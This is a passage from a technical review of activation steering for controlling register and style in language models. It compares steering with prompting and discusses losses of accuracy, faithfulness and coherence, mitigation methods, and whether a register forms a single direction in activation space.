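Training sets w and b, so the model is steered only at tokens whose activations indicate that steering is needed. In a test on three personality traits in Llama-3.2-3B, with strengths chosen to keep the text as coherent as prompting did, an ordinary difference of means at one layer scored 28.9 out of 100, the new method 66.8 and prompting 91.5. But trained vectors with a constant strength scored 95.8 when added at every layer, so steering can match prompting without varying the strength by token.

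### Using a vector and an instruction together

Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, computed vectors for format instructions, such as answering in lowercase or in JSON (a structured data format). They compared prompts with and without the instruction, and set the strength separately at each token:

α = m − h · u

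Here u is the vector scaled to length 1, and m is the average of h · u on prompts that contain the instruction. Steering leaves h unchanged at any token where h · u already equals m.

With no written instruction, the vectors raised compliance from about 10% to 30%. Writing the instruction in the prompt got 60% to 90%, so the vector was a poor substitute. As an addition, it clearly helped two of the four models. Heyman and Vandeputte reran this experiment and also measured coherence:

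| Model | Compliance, instruction only | With vector | Coherence, instruction only | With vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Mini | 72.5 | 81.7 | 84.6 | 79.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 66.8 | 79.0 | 88.6 | 84.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 61.8 | 62.5 | 81.5 | 80.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 85.7 | 88.7 | 94.8 | 94.6 |

The two models that gained most also lost about five points of coherence.

In other experiments, too, the combination was stronger than the prompt alone. Sampedro Mazon, Yoon and Saad (2026), in *What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?*, gave models occupational roles, including a corporate lawyer, a law professor and a cashier. Where the text stayed coherent enough to use, adding a weak vector to the role prompt raised the share of coherent answers fully in role by 5 to 7.8 percentage points. With *DIAL*, the score on *AxBench* concepts rose from 1.049 for the prompt alone to 1.198 for the prompt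 and vector together. Adding a vector may not help with an easy style, since Xu and Sheng's system prompt already got 99% adherence.

### Is the strength really adjustable?

The most plausible advantage of a vector over a prompt is graded control. *DIAL* tested prompting the model to follow an instruction at a numerical level between 0 and 2, and this did not give fine control.

Stolfo and colleagues got better results with a vector for brevity. They asked Phi-3 for a film plot, and at steering strengths of 0, 5, 10, 20 and 40 it wrote 324, 228, 203, 81 and 23 words. A user can ask for 80 words in the prompt, but formality has no such unit, so a numerical strength setting would be more useful there.

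The evidence that the effect grows smoothly with steering strength (α) is weaker for register. Braun and colleagues' summaries did not keep getting simpler as α rose, and with Xu and Sheng's edit, adherence jumped from 45% to 95% after a small increase in α.

There is also a way to get graded control from the prompt itself. Classifier-free guidance runs the model twice for each token, with and without the instruction, and combines the probabilities:

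p(token) ∝ p_plain(token)^(1−g) · p_prompted(token)^g

Suppose that "do not" has a probability of 20% without a formality instruction and 90% with it, and that "don't" is the only alternative. The combined probability of "do not" is then 60% at g = 0.5, 90% at g = 1 and 99.7% at g = 2. Guidance requires no examples or vector, but it needs access to the model's token probabilities and more computation. In *DIAL*'s speed tests with common serving software, guidance cut tokens per second to between 41% and 86% of normal.

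The adapter in *DIAL* learns to imitate guidance in a single run and works at 96% to 99% of normal speed. On Gemma-2-9B, its scores for personas such as "be humorous" rose from 12.0 without instructions to 76.4 at g = 1 and 91.4 at g = 2. So a smooth scale is possible, but this one comes from a trained adapter rather than a fixed vector.

### Saving space in the prompt

A vector takes up no room in the context window, the text a model can take into account at once. Xu and Sheng's longest creative prompt, for Shakespearean poetry, is about 160 words, or perhaps 3% of the 8,192-token window they tested, so a vector would save little space. The saving would matter more for a prompt with pages of example texts.

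### Long conversations

Xu and Sheng also claim that their edit lasts longer than a prompt. They ran conversations of up to 40 turns and deleted the oldest text whenever the context window filled up. The prompted style vanished at turn 36 because the deleted text included the system prompt, while the edited model stayed above 98% adherence. Deleting old messages but keeping the system prompt would avoid this, so the test provides little evidence about whether a prompted style fades while the prompt remains in context.

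But prompted styles fade over a conversation. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites research in which instructions lost influence within eight rounds, possibly because the model's attention to the system prompt weakens as the conversation gets longer. In *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), three hosted models drifted back towards their usual manner over 100 turns. Sarcastic personas became less hostile and cold ones warmer.

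Evidence is mixed on whether steering holds up better than prompting over a long conversation, though it should, since a vector acts on every new token. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* reports the share of replies that were both fluent and on target in 20-turn conversations with Qwen3-8B about five concepts. That share fell from 91% to 71% with prompting and from 93% to 80% with the filtered vector. With an ordinary difference-of-means vector, it fell from 36% to 10% because the model got stuck repeating itself. Bad replies stay in the conversation and can make later ones worse.

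Sampedro Mazon and colleagues found no dependable advantage over 30 turns. The table shows average role scores from 0 to 3:

| Condition | Qwen, turns 1–5 | Qwen, turns 26–30 | Llama, turns 1–5 | Llama, turns 26–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 2.37 | 2.19 | 2.44 | 2.11 |
| Vector | 2.42 | 2.32 | 2.16 | 2.03 |
| Both | 2.62 | 2.21 | 2.44 | 2.24 |

On Qwen, the difference between the vector's decline and the prompt's could be due to chance, because each condition had only 18 conversations. On Llama, the vector declined more slowly but started from a lower score. Repeating the style instruction occasionally is a simpler remedy. Xu and Sheng repeated the instruction at every turn, which preserved the style but used 40% of the context window. Repeating it every ten turns would use far less.

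### Styles that are hard to describe

Many methods for computing vectors start from a written description of the style, so they don't help a user who can't describe it. Only vectors computed from existing texts need no description, and the user could paste some of those texts into the prompt instead. For general language features on Llama, adding three pairs of examples to the prompt raised the score from 2.74 to 3.20, compared with 2.83 for the vector. Imitating a particular author from samples is harder.

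Vectors are also bad at very specific styles. Xu and Sheng tried to use them to make a model answer as a botanist specialising in subtropical orchids, but the answers were inconsistent and lacked the expertise that a prompt produced.

Steering may be more useful when the instruction is clear but the model doesn't follow it. Stolfo and colleagues told a model not to use the word "step", but it used the word anyway. Their first vector, computed from instructions to avoid a word, made the word more likely. Subtracting a vector for including the word worked. This could help remove a stock phrase that spoils a casual register.

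### When a vector is worth the trouble

Steering requires access to the model's internals, which can be a serious restriction. If a stronger hosted model follows a style prompt well, there is little reason to switch to a weaker open model just to steer it.

The need for tuning is the other main drawback of steering, and tuning doesn't always work. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues computed role vectors in the same way for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and the vectors were about equally reproducible. In a search over layers and strengths, 37 of 70 settings raised Qwen's average role score above its unsteered level, but none of the 103 settings tried on Llama did. Other researchers have steered the same Llama model with different methods, so the failure may be specific to this method. Even on Qwen, the gain from a single strength ranged from 3.3 to 50 percentage points depending on the role.

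It makes sense to start with a good prompt, then add a few examples of the target register and measure how often the answers comply. If they nearly always do, adding a vector will help little. If the model is open and still returns to its usual style, the best-supported option is to add a weak vector on top of the prompt. Using a vector alone makes most sense for an application that runs one open model for a long time and needs an adjustable style, because the developers then have to tune the vector only once.

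## Losses of accuracy, meaning and coherence

Steering can make a model give wrong answers, change the meaning of a text, or write text that makes no sense. Reported accuracy losses on exam questions range from half a percentage point to nearly 50 points, depending on the method, the steering strength and the style. Few of these experiments steered register, and the accuracy of formal, casual and poetic answers is largely unmeasured.

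### Three kinds of damage

Suppose a model has to explain why the bridge is closing, or rewrite "Ice will close the bridge tomorrow" more formally.

| Damage | Example | Usual test |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | The closure is attributable to high winds. | Questions with known answers |
| Changed meaning | Ice may necessitate the closure of the bridge tomorrow. | Comparison with the source text |
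| Broken text | The closure of the closure of the closure of | Coherence ratings, perplexity, counts of repeated words |

The most common accuracy test is MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions from 57 academic and professional subjects. Each question has four options, so guessing scores about 25%.

Human raters or a judge model test whether meaning is preserved by looking for contradictions between the output and its source. Automatic similarity scores take less effort, but they can miss a change from "will" to "may" when the rest of the sentence matches.

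Repetition is the easiest kind of damage to measure. Distinct-2 is the number of different adjacent word pairs in a text divided by the total number of pairs. "You're gonna you're gonna you're gonna" has five pairs but only two different ones, so it scores 0.4. A false sentence can get a perfect score on both Distinct-2 and coherence, so a minimum coherence score like the one Subbiah and colleagues used doesn't protect against factual errors.

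### Auto Steer on exam questions

*Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest losses. The paper tests Auto Steer, a tool from the company Goodfire that turns a written request, such as "be funny", into a steering edit. It generates texts with and without the requested behaviour, looks for SAE features that distinguish them, and calculates a value for each one.

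The 14 requests included professional and formal, technical and detailed, concise, diplomatic, humorous, creative and emotional. For each one, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B answered 171 MMLU questions, three per subject, and had to reason in writing before choosing an option. GPT-4o-mini scored the reasoning from 1 to 5 for coherence and for how well it matched the request. These are the averages over all 14 styles:

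| Model and method | Match with request | Coherence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, no style request | 2.78 | 4.57 | 64.1% |
| 8B, prompt | 2.98 | 4.63 | 66.2% |
| 8B, Auto Steer | 3.34 | 2.24 | 46.3% |
| 8B, both | 3.86 | 2.52 | 52.9% |
| 70B, no style request | 3.09 | 4.95 | 85.5% |
| 70B, prompt | 3.11 | 4.95 | 86.9% |
| 70B, Auto Steer | 3.57 | 3.89 | 73.4% |
| 70B, both | 3.33 | 4.41 | 79.0% |

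Auto Steer reduced accuracy by 20 percentage points on the small model and 13.5 on the large one, compared with prompting. Prompting didn't reduce accuracy, but it had very little effect on style. On the 70B model, it raised the match with the requested style by only 0.02 points, so this experiment doesn't show that a prompt can change style strongly without reducing accuracy.

The losses varied widely by style. On the 8B model, accuracy under Auto Steer was 61.4% for persuasive answers and 60.8% for both concise and diplomatic ones, but 33.3% for emotional answers, 32.2% for humorous ones and 24.7% for "educational and accessible" ones. With 171 questions, each figure has a margin of error of roughly 7 points, so chance could explain the small losses but not the large ones.

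The control answers already scored 4.9 out of 5 for professional style, because academic questions tend to get formal, analytical answers anyway. Technical and diplomatic styles also started at 4 or above. Auto Steer had little to change in these cases, so the results are not enough to conclude that formal steering is safe. A formality vector might do more damage in a casual chat, where it would have to change the style more.

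The educational result is the most surprising, because an explanation for beginners shouldn't need to be inaccurate. On the 70B model, educational answers held up better, at 62.0%, while motivational ones fell to 36.3%. Since the worst style differs between the two models, the features that Auto Steer edited may matter more than the style itself.

Sprejer and colleagues used only Goodfire's default strength. They acknowledge that a lower strength might have done less damage, and that the default may have been harsher on the smaller model. Editing SAE features also differs from adding a difference of means, so the figures don't transfer directly to a vector computed from formal and casual texts.

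### Failed formatting or failed reasoning?

The models had to mark their final choice with an answer tag, and Sprejer and colleagues counted a missing tag as a wrong answer. Some of the loss of accuracy may therefore come from models that worked out the right answer but left out the tag. Sprejer and colleagues don't report how many answers lacked one.

A simple calculation gives the most that formatting could explain. If t is the share of answers with a valid tag and a is the accuracy of those answers, then

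measured accuracy = t × a

If steering did not harm reasoning at all, a would stay at the level of the prompted model. On the 8B model, t would then have to be 46.3/66.2, or 70%, so missing tags in 30% of answers would account for the entire average loss. Tags would have to be missing from 63% of answers to account for the loss with the educational style, and from about 16% to account for the average loss on the 70B model.

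These shares aren't absurd, given how incoherent many of the answers were. Sprejer and colleagues report that missing tags strongly correlated with incoherent responses. The missing tags are therefore less likely to be mere formatting errors, since a model whose reasoning has become incoherent will probably omit the tag too.

Some evidence suggests that reasoning partly survived. Across all conditions, answers with coherence near 1 were still correct 30% to 35% of the time, which is better than guessing, even though every missing tag counted as an error. If half of those answers had no tag, the other half were correct 60% to 70% of the time.

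The correlation between coherence and reasoning, about 0.30 on both models, is too weak to support Sprejer and colleagues' further claim that a loss of coherence directly predicts a loss of reasoning. It accounts for only 9% of the variation between answers, and hard questions could lower both scores even without steering. Checking the untagged answers for a final choice would settle the question with fairly little work.

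### Much smaller losses with other methods

Xu and Sheng also tested knowledge after a style edit, and found very little damage:

| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | TruthfulQA before | TruthfulQA after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 69.24 | 68.75 | 59.05 | 55.64 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.12 | 69.44 | 60.17 | 56.81 |

Scores on five other tests of knowledge, common sense and inference fell by at most 1.2 points. The drop on TruthfulQA was larger and almost the same in both models. Xu and Sheng suspect that the edit makes the model slightly more likely to state unverified claims confidently. They don't say which style they used for these tests, so it is unclear whether a poetic edit lowers scores more than a concise one.

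Sprejer and colleagues found losses many times larger than Xu and Sheng did. Xu and Sheng tuned the strength for each style, which probably explains much of the gap. The test format may explain some of the rest. Researchers often score these benchmarks by comparing the probabilities of the listed options, in which case the model writes no text that could become incoherent. When the model reasons in writing, it generates hundreds of steered tokens before the answer, and an early mistake becomes part of the context for everything after it.

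Vectors for other traits also tend to affect MMLU only mildly at moderate strengths. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports losses of 1 to 3 points for vectors that change moral judgements. Braun cites earlier work that found losses of a couple of points at strengths of 1 and −1. Accuracy keeps falling at higher strengths, as *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* found when steering towards "evil".

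However, a stable MMLU score does not rule out other changes in a model's behavior. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026), a vector for hallucination lowered the success rate of harmful requests by 39 to 85 percentage points, while MMLU and coherence stayed almost unchanged. This change was welcome, but a user who checked only MMLU would have missed it.

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* compared 23 methods on two Gemma-2 models, with separate tests of fluency, relevance, knowledge, mathematics, truthfulness and safety. No activation method expressed the target concept more strongly than prompting without also causing more side effects overall. For a plain difference of means on the 2-billion-parameter model, the exchange was poor. These are changes from the unsteered model on scales from 0 to 2:

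| Method and language of the question | Concept | Relevance | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt, English | +0.96 | −0.11 | −0.01 |
| Prompt, other languages | +1.03 | −0.20 | −0.02 |
| Difference of means, English | +0.31 | −0.27 | −0.26 |
| Difference of means, other languages | +0.31 | −0.61 | −0.58 |

The vector produced as much of the concept in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish as in English, but did more than twice the damage. The targets were concepts rather than registers, but the same problem probably affects style vectors, so if a user has tuned one on English questions, a good style score in Italian doesn't show that the Italian text is sound.

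### Summaries that contradict their source

A summary makes changes of meaning easier to see, because a reader can compare it with the original. Braun and colleagues steered the topic, sentiment, toxicity and reading level of summaries of chat conversations, news articles and scientific papers. Reading level is the closest of the four to register. They had GPT-5-mini score 250 summaries at each strength from 0 to 1:

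| α | Simplicity | Faithfulness to source | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.06 | 0.68 | 0.38 |
| −1.5 | 0.14 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| −1 | 0.17 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| −0.5 | 0.41 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| 1.5 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.45 |

Gentle steering changed the reading level with little loss of faithfulness. At α = 0.5 the summaries were about as simple as they got at any strength, and almost as faithful as the unsteered ones. At α = −1 they were far more complex, and faithfulness fell by only 0.04. Steering beyond 1 in either direction barely changed the reading level further and did a lot of harm. Braun and colleagues place the substantial decline above 2, but in this table it has clearly begun by 1.5.

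They describe two stages of damage. The model first makes up details that suit the target, and at higher strengths it repeats words associated with it. In one of their examples, people criticise the airline Finnair in the unsteered summary over its flights in Ukrainian airspace. In the summary with positive steering at α = 1.5, Finnair wins praise for reassuring its passengers.

Steering reading level seems to cause fewer contradictions than steering sentiment. Braun and colleagues counted contradictions in 25 news summaries per setting. In a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the count rose from 4 without steering to 10 with negative sentiment and 9 with positive sentiment, at a strength of 1.5. Steering towards complex language gave 7, and steering towards simple language gave 5. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the count was 1 without steering, 3 and 4 with the two sentiments, and 2 with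 complex language. The difference makes sense, because a cheerful summary of bad news has to omit or invent things, while a simple summary doesn't. But with so few summaries, a rise from 4 to 7 could easily be due to chance.

Changing register can still subtly change meaning. One source article reports a warning that the United States was days away from causing an economic disaster unless politicians acted. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model, steered and prompted towards complex language, turned this warning into a statement of fact, writing that the country "is precipitating a global economic calamity". The version in simple language kept the condition. The prompt may have contributed as much as the vector, but this kind of error is worth looking for. Hedges belong to the conversational end of Biber's Dimension 1, so a vector that makes text more formal might remove some of them and make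 claims sound more certain.

Braun and colleagues found that steering one property mostly left the others they measured unchanged until the text broke down. Steering reading level, for instance, didn't noticeably change topic, sentiment or toxicity. The one exception was that steering towards toxicity also made the sentiment more negative. These are average scores for broad properties, so they wouldn't show factual errors such as a wrong date.

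### Formal and casual sentences about the same event

*Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (Du, Shi and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of how formal and casual steering affects meaning. The researchers gave a Llama model an event, such as a restaurant changing its reservation times, and a good or bad outcome. The prompt asked for one sentence in a particular tone, while the vector steered the model towards a different tone.

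GPT-4o compared each steered sentence with four alternatives: no steering, a random direction, a wrong tone and the opposite tone. When the prompt asked for casual English and the vector was formal, the steered sentence won all 160 comparisons. In the reverse case, it won 158 and lost 2. All 80 of these steered sentences preserved whether the outcome was good or bad. Across all four pairs of tones, including restrained and enthusiastic, 150 of 152 steered sentences did so.

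This result is more impressive because the steering vector was large. Du and colleagues define strength relative to the typical size of a single number in the activation, and they used a strength of 50. For an activation of 4,096 numbers, the added vector is about 78% as long as the activation itself.

The test of meaning was lenient, though. GPT-4o checked only whether the outcome was still positive or negative, so a sentence that moved the change from Monday to Tuesday would have passed. Errors also have little time to build up in a single sentence. Du and colleagues had removed the vector's component along a sentiment direction, which may have protected the property they were checking.

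A smaller test covered the shift from specialist to child-friendly language, which is closer to a change of technical register. All 20 outputs kept their outcome, but 5 had visible defects of form.

### Why steering damages content

*Unfamiliar activations.* During training, later layers see only the activations that earlier layers normally produce. Steering can push an activation outside this range, and then the later layers may decode it badly. *Why Steering Works* (2026) models this with a factor that shrinks as the activation moves away from the normal range:

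validity = (1 + d²/L)⁻ᵖ

Here d is the distance along the steering line from the nearest normal point, and L and p control how quickly validity falls. With L = p = 1, validity is 0.96 at a distance of 0.2, 0.5 at a distance of 1 and 0.1 at a distance of 3. The curve is nearly flat at first and then drops, much like the fluency scores for reading level. The formula is an assumption about the shape of the decline and doesn't explain what goes wrong in the later layers.

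*The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports that, in a task with numerical distributions, the activations for different distributions lay along a curve. Steering in a straight line between points on the curve produced abnormal predictions that did not match the target. Predictions stayed much closer to the target when steering followed the curve. It is not known whether the activations for different levels of formality also lie along a curve.

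Distance from the normal range is a good explanation for repetition and nonsense, but a less convincing one for a fluent summary with an invented detail. It also can't explain another result from *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, where weak steering sometimes improved scores unrelated to the target, and reversing the vector removed or reversed the gain. If only distance mattered, there would be no particular reason for the vector's sign to affect the scores.

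The sign would matter if v contained something besides the target trait, such as content from the contrast texts. The restaurant-review vector clearly did, since it added food throughout a text about a family's day in 1980. A humour vector might similarly reduce accuracy, because jokes often contain false statements and the average difference between joking and serious answers could include that falsehood. Using formal and casual examples that state the same facts should avoid most of this problem. There seems to be no published comparison of accuracy with matched and unmatched examples.

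A language model learns to imitate many kinds of document, some more reliable than others. If the chattier documents in its training text tend to be less reliable, steering towards a chatty register might also make the model's claims less reliable.

Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, found that models do connect the two. They invented biographies for 1,000 people and gave each person two conflicting sets of facts, including birth dates and universities. One set appeared in one style and the other in a different style. After fine-tuning LLaMA-2-7B on both, they checked which version the model considered more probable. A score of 50% would mean no preference:

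| Preferred style | Other style | Share of facts |
|---|---|---|
| News | Novels | 63.9% |
| News | Social media | 60.7% |
| Scientific reports | Novels | 61.8% |
| Scientific reports | Social media | 59.1% |
| Correct spelling | Poor spelling | 59.5% |

The models showed no preference between news and scientific reports, or between novels and social media. The preference for news over social media grew with model size in another model family.

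Li and colleagues think that models learn to favour styles whose facts agree with most other texts. To test this, they added neutrally worded texts that supported either the news or the novels. The preference for news over novels disappeared when both had equal support, and it reversed when nine out of ten of the added texts agreed with the novels. The model therefore seems to use style as a clue to which facts are worth learning, rather than preferring formality itself.

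These results may not apply to steering, because Li and colleagues studied which facts a model learns, while steering changes what it writes later. One of their checks also counts against a connection. When they tested the model with statements in the style of a novel, it still preferred the facts from the news 64.8% of the time, so changing the register during recall didn't bring out the facts it had learned in that register.

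The losses with Auto Steer don't fit this explanation very well either. Humorous and emotional answers did badly, as it would predict, but educational ones did worst on the small model, even though textbooks are among the most reliable sources. Xu and Sheng's drop on TruthfulQA fits better, since that test is full of misconceptions that careless writers repeat. So far, the idea is plausible but untested.

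### The missing accuracy test

Nobody appears to have steered one model towards formal, casual and poetic English with tuned vectors and then counted its correct answers. Sprejer and colleagues come closest for formal and technical English, but they used SAE features at a single strength. Their closest style to poetic is "creative and imaginative", and they have no casual style. Leino and Karlgren used TruthfulQA questions, but compared only the style of the answers.

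Such a test would need only a few hundred questions, several steering strengths for each register, and a prompted version with a similar change of style. The researchers should report missing answers separately from wrong ones, and should also steer with a random vector of the same length. If the random vector does as much harm as the formal one, the cause is probably the disturbance itself; if it does less, the cause is something in the examples or the register.

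### Ways to limit the damage

The easiest way to limit these losses is to steer at a lower strength. For reading level, most of the effect appeared at strengths too low to cause serious losses, and adding a prompt allows the strength to be reduced further. Braun and colleagues found that combining prompting with steering gave the best balance of control and quality, although at high strengths it did more damage than steering alone.

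*A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) links broken text to activations that have drifted in length or direction, and rescales each steered activation to its original length, as Leino and Karlgren did. Rescaling restores the length but not the direction. For example, adding a vector 78% as long as the activation, at right angles to it, makes the result 27% longer and turns it by 38 degrees, and the turn remains after rescaling. Keeping the original length is also not always best. In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026), letting the length grow modestly at high steering strengths cut perplexity by a factor of up to 1.8 with little change in the steering effect.

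*Steering only where needed.* *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), like Stolfo and colleagues' method, moves an activation to a set position s along the vector, but only if its current position ρ is below a boundary m:

h' = h + (s − ρ)u if ρ < m

Here u is v scaled to length 1. With a boundary of 0 and a target of 2, an activation at −1 gets a push of 3, while one at 1 gets none. This rule should suit register, because a sentence that is already formal doesn't need more formality. Braun and colleagues tried a similar rule on a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model, skipping any token already further along the steering direction than the average positive example. This reduced the damage to the text but also weakened the change in reading level.

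*Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) takes nearly the opposite approach. It rotates activations towards the target direction, and allows a larger rotation for those already more aligned with it. With a setting of 2, an activation with a cosine similarity of 0.3 to the target can rise to 0.6, but one at 0.02 can rise only to 0.04. Activations at tokens unrelated to the trait therefore barely change. This could be too cautious for register, since the user may want to change neutral sentences.

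*Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) trains a diffusion model, the type of model behind many image generators, on ordinary activations. After steering, the method adds noise to the activation and uses the diffusion model to remove it, which pulls the activation back towards the normal range while keeping the steered concept. This addresses the cause of broken text more directly than rescaling does, but it requires training a second model.

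*Removing a known side effect.* Du and colleagues protected sentiment by subtracting the part of the tone vector that pointed along it. If b is a direction of length 1 for the property to protect, the cleaned vector is

v' = v − (v · b)b

For the earlier vector (3, 2), where the second number tracked length, b is (0, 1) and v' is (3, 0). The method works only for properties the user has thought of and can express as a direction. Accuracy is unlikely to be one of them, because a direction that separates true from false statements would not contain the facts themselves.

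These methods all aim mainly at fluency or at limiting unrelated changes, and no one seems to have tested whether any of them preserves factual accuracy when the target is a register. Where accuracy matters, it is safer to have the unsteered model work out the answer and to use steering only to rewrite it. The vector then can't interfere with the reasoning, and the user can compare the styled version with the plain draft. Rewriting can still lose meaning, as Tran and colleagues' Reddit comments did at higher steering strengths, so names, numbers, dates and words like "may" and "unless" are worth checking against the draft.

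## Whether a register is one direction or many

One vector is often enough to make text more formal or more casual. This doesn't show that the vector contains everything the model represents about formality, or that formal, technical and poetic writing lie on one line. Papers on steering tend to show only that the vector changes formality, but present the other two claims as if they had been shown too.

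### Three claims and their tests

| Claim | Test | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| One vector is enough to shift a register | Add the vector and check whether the text changes | Good for formal and casual, poor for verse |
| One vector carries all the model's information about a register | Remove the direction and check whether any trace of the register remains | No direct test; indirect evidence counts against it |
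| All registers lie on one common axis | Compute a vector for each register and compare them | Only indirect comparisons, mostly against it |

Steering with a single vector can work even if a register is not a single direction. For example, a model might represent long words with one number and full forms such as "do not" with another. If half the formal texts are at (4, 0), the other half are at (0, 4), and all the casual texts are at (0, 0), the difference between the formal and casual means is (2, 2). Adding this vector raises both numbers, so steering works.

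Removing this direction from every text moves the formal texts to (2, −2) and (−2, 2), with the casual texts halfway between them at (0, 0). The formal and casual averages are then equal, and no straight boundary separates the two groups. But distance from (0, 0) still identifies every formal text, and later layers could use that distance because they aren't limited to straight boundaries.

The evidence for the first claim is strong. Subbiah and colleagues found that formal and informal tone were among the easiest traits to steer. When Du and colleagues steered between formal and casual sentences, the steered sentences won almost every comparison. A second judge, Claude Sonnet 5, repeated all 608 of their tone comparisons and preferred the steered sentence in 569, about as often as GPT-4o had.

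Because GPT-4o had written the texts used to derive the formal–casual direction, the researchers then tested it on human writing. A person wrote 20 pairs of formal and casual sentences about events that the researchers hadn't used. The direction correctly ranked the formal sentence as more formal in 18 pairs, compared with about 10 for random directions. The test is small, but it makes it less likely that the vector encodes only GPT-4o's idea of formality.

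Xu and Sheng go further and present their eight styles as strong evidence that models encode styles as linear directions. Their edits show that one direction can bring out a style, but steering would have worked just as well in the example above, where the model kept two separate numbers.

### What is left after removing a direction

Researchers test the second claim by erasing a concept from the activations and then trying to detect it. *LEACE* (2023) gives a formula for erasing a concept so that no linear classifier can detect it, while changing the activations as little as possible.

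*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports such a test for a different concept, whether an answer is correct. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, a classifier reading Llama-3B's activations scored 0.941. After one learned direction was removed, it scored 0.479, and scores for the four other models also fell to about chance. A second method repeatedly removes whichever direction a classifier is relying on. After 32 removals, the score for the same Llama model was still 0.73.

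An ordinary linear classifier can't separate two groups whose averages are equal, and removing one well-chosen direction is enough to equalize the averages of any two groups. The removal in the example above did this without removing all the information. The classifier's accuracy falling to chance is therefore a weak test of whether a concept is one direction.

A stricter test would ask the model for a formal letter and remove the formality direction from every layer while it writes. If the letter were still formal, the model must have used something other than that direction. *LEACE* describes a procedure for erasing a concept from every layer and applies it to parts of speech, but nobody seems to have tried it on a register.

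Du and colleagues come closest, although they took the unusual step of removing tone from differences between activations. For each event and tone, they subtracted the activation of a sentence with a bad outcome from that of a sentence with a good one. They removed the part of this difference that all tones shared, which is ordinary sentiment, and looked at how the rest varied between formal, casual, enthusiastic and restrained sentences. They erased three directions, because the averages for four tones can differ from their common centre along at most three.

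Erasing the three directions left 46% to 54% of the tone measures on new events in Llama, Mistral and Gemma, while erasing three random directions left essentially 100%. The three directions clearly matter, but it's hard to tell whether the remaining half is information about tone. One of the measures is how often a simple classifier names the right tone, and guessing would be right a quarter of the time. The test also used only 33 events, so the averages would differ a little by chance even if no information about tone were left.

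The same paper has a clearer result for sentiment. The shared sentiment direction was nearly identical to the average difference on new events, with a median cosine similarity of 0.95 to 0.98. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones.) But the shared direction accounted for only 17% to 30% of the squared length of the difference for a typical pair of sentences, so most of that difference lay in other directions.

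Braun's two-choice questions provide similar evidence. If the differences within his pairs are of similar length, the steering vector accounts for only about a quarter of the squared length of a typical difference, even for the traits that were easiest to steer. Some of the rest is content unrelated to the trait, so this doesn't prove that the trait has other directions, but the rest is large enough to include them.

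### Seven aspects of one author's style

Tran and colleagues looked for those other directions in the style of individual authors. They start with an exemplar, a sample of the author's posts, and have the model rewrite it so that one aspect becomes its opposite. For example, a funny passage becomes serious, or a first-person passage moves to the third person. They do this for tone, vocabulary, perspective, structure, figurative language, syntax and surface features such as capitals and emoji. The vector for an aspect d is

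s_d = h(exemplar) − average of h(rewrites for aspect d)

where h is the activation averaged over all tokens. There are four rewrites per aspect. Vocabulary is the aspect closest to register, since its prompt suggests contrasts such as formal and informal, technical and conversational, or poetic and plain.

The rewrites did not always isolate the intended aspect. GPT-4.1 scored how much each rewrite had changed along six aspects, and the first column below shows how often the intended one had changed most. The second column shows the length of the remainder (the part of the vector left after removing the direction that all the aspects share) as a fraction of the whole vector's length. The third shows the style match from steering Llama-3.2-3B with that aspect alone, on the cosine scale from the earlier test of strengths, where the unsteered model scored −0.196.

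| Aspect | Intended aspect changed most | Remainder | Style match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 0.985 | 0.370 | 0.310 |
| Tone | 0.935 | 0.359 | 0.427 |
| Syntax | 0.870 | 0.549 | 0.333 |
| Perspective | 0.635 | 0.822 | 0.403 |
| Figurative language | 0.505 | 0.832 | 0.463 |
| Structure | 0.255 | 0.831 | 0.399 |

At first, every pair of aspect vectors pointed in broadly the same direction. Tran and colleagues call the shared part an authorship backbone. After they removed it, 9 of the 15 pairs had negative cosine similarities, and the vectors for perspective and structure pointed away from those for syntax and vocabulary.

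The remainders average 63% of the length of the original vectors. A vector with a remainder of that length has a shared part about 78% as long as the original. The two percentages add up to more than 100 because the parts are at right angles, so it is the squares of their lengths that add up to the square of the original length.

The 63% is also less certain than it looks. A remainder can't be longer than the vector it came from, so each ratio must lie between 0 and 1. For 15 authors with an average ratio of 0.82, the standard deviation can be at most about 0.40, but Tran and colleagues report 0.487 for perspective and 0.474 for structure. They may have calculated something slightly different from their published formula.

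A two-dimensional example shows why the remainders, the parts of each vector left after removing the shared direction, could matter. Suppose one aspect of a register has the vector (5, 3) and another has (5, −3). Their cosine similarity is 16/34, or 0.47, so they look moderately alike. Removing their shared direction, (1, 0), leaves (0, 3) and (0, −3), which are exact opposites. The average of the original vectors is (5, 0), which keeps what the aspects share and loses both remainders.

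### Could the pattern be an accident of the method?

Some of this disagreement follows from the arithmetic. If the removed direction is the average of the aspect vectors, or close to it, the remainders must sum to nearly zero. Some of them then have to cancel others, even if none of them has anything to do with style. For k remainders of equal length that sum to zero, the average cosine similarity between two of them is

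−1/(k − 1)

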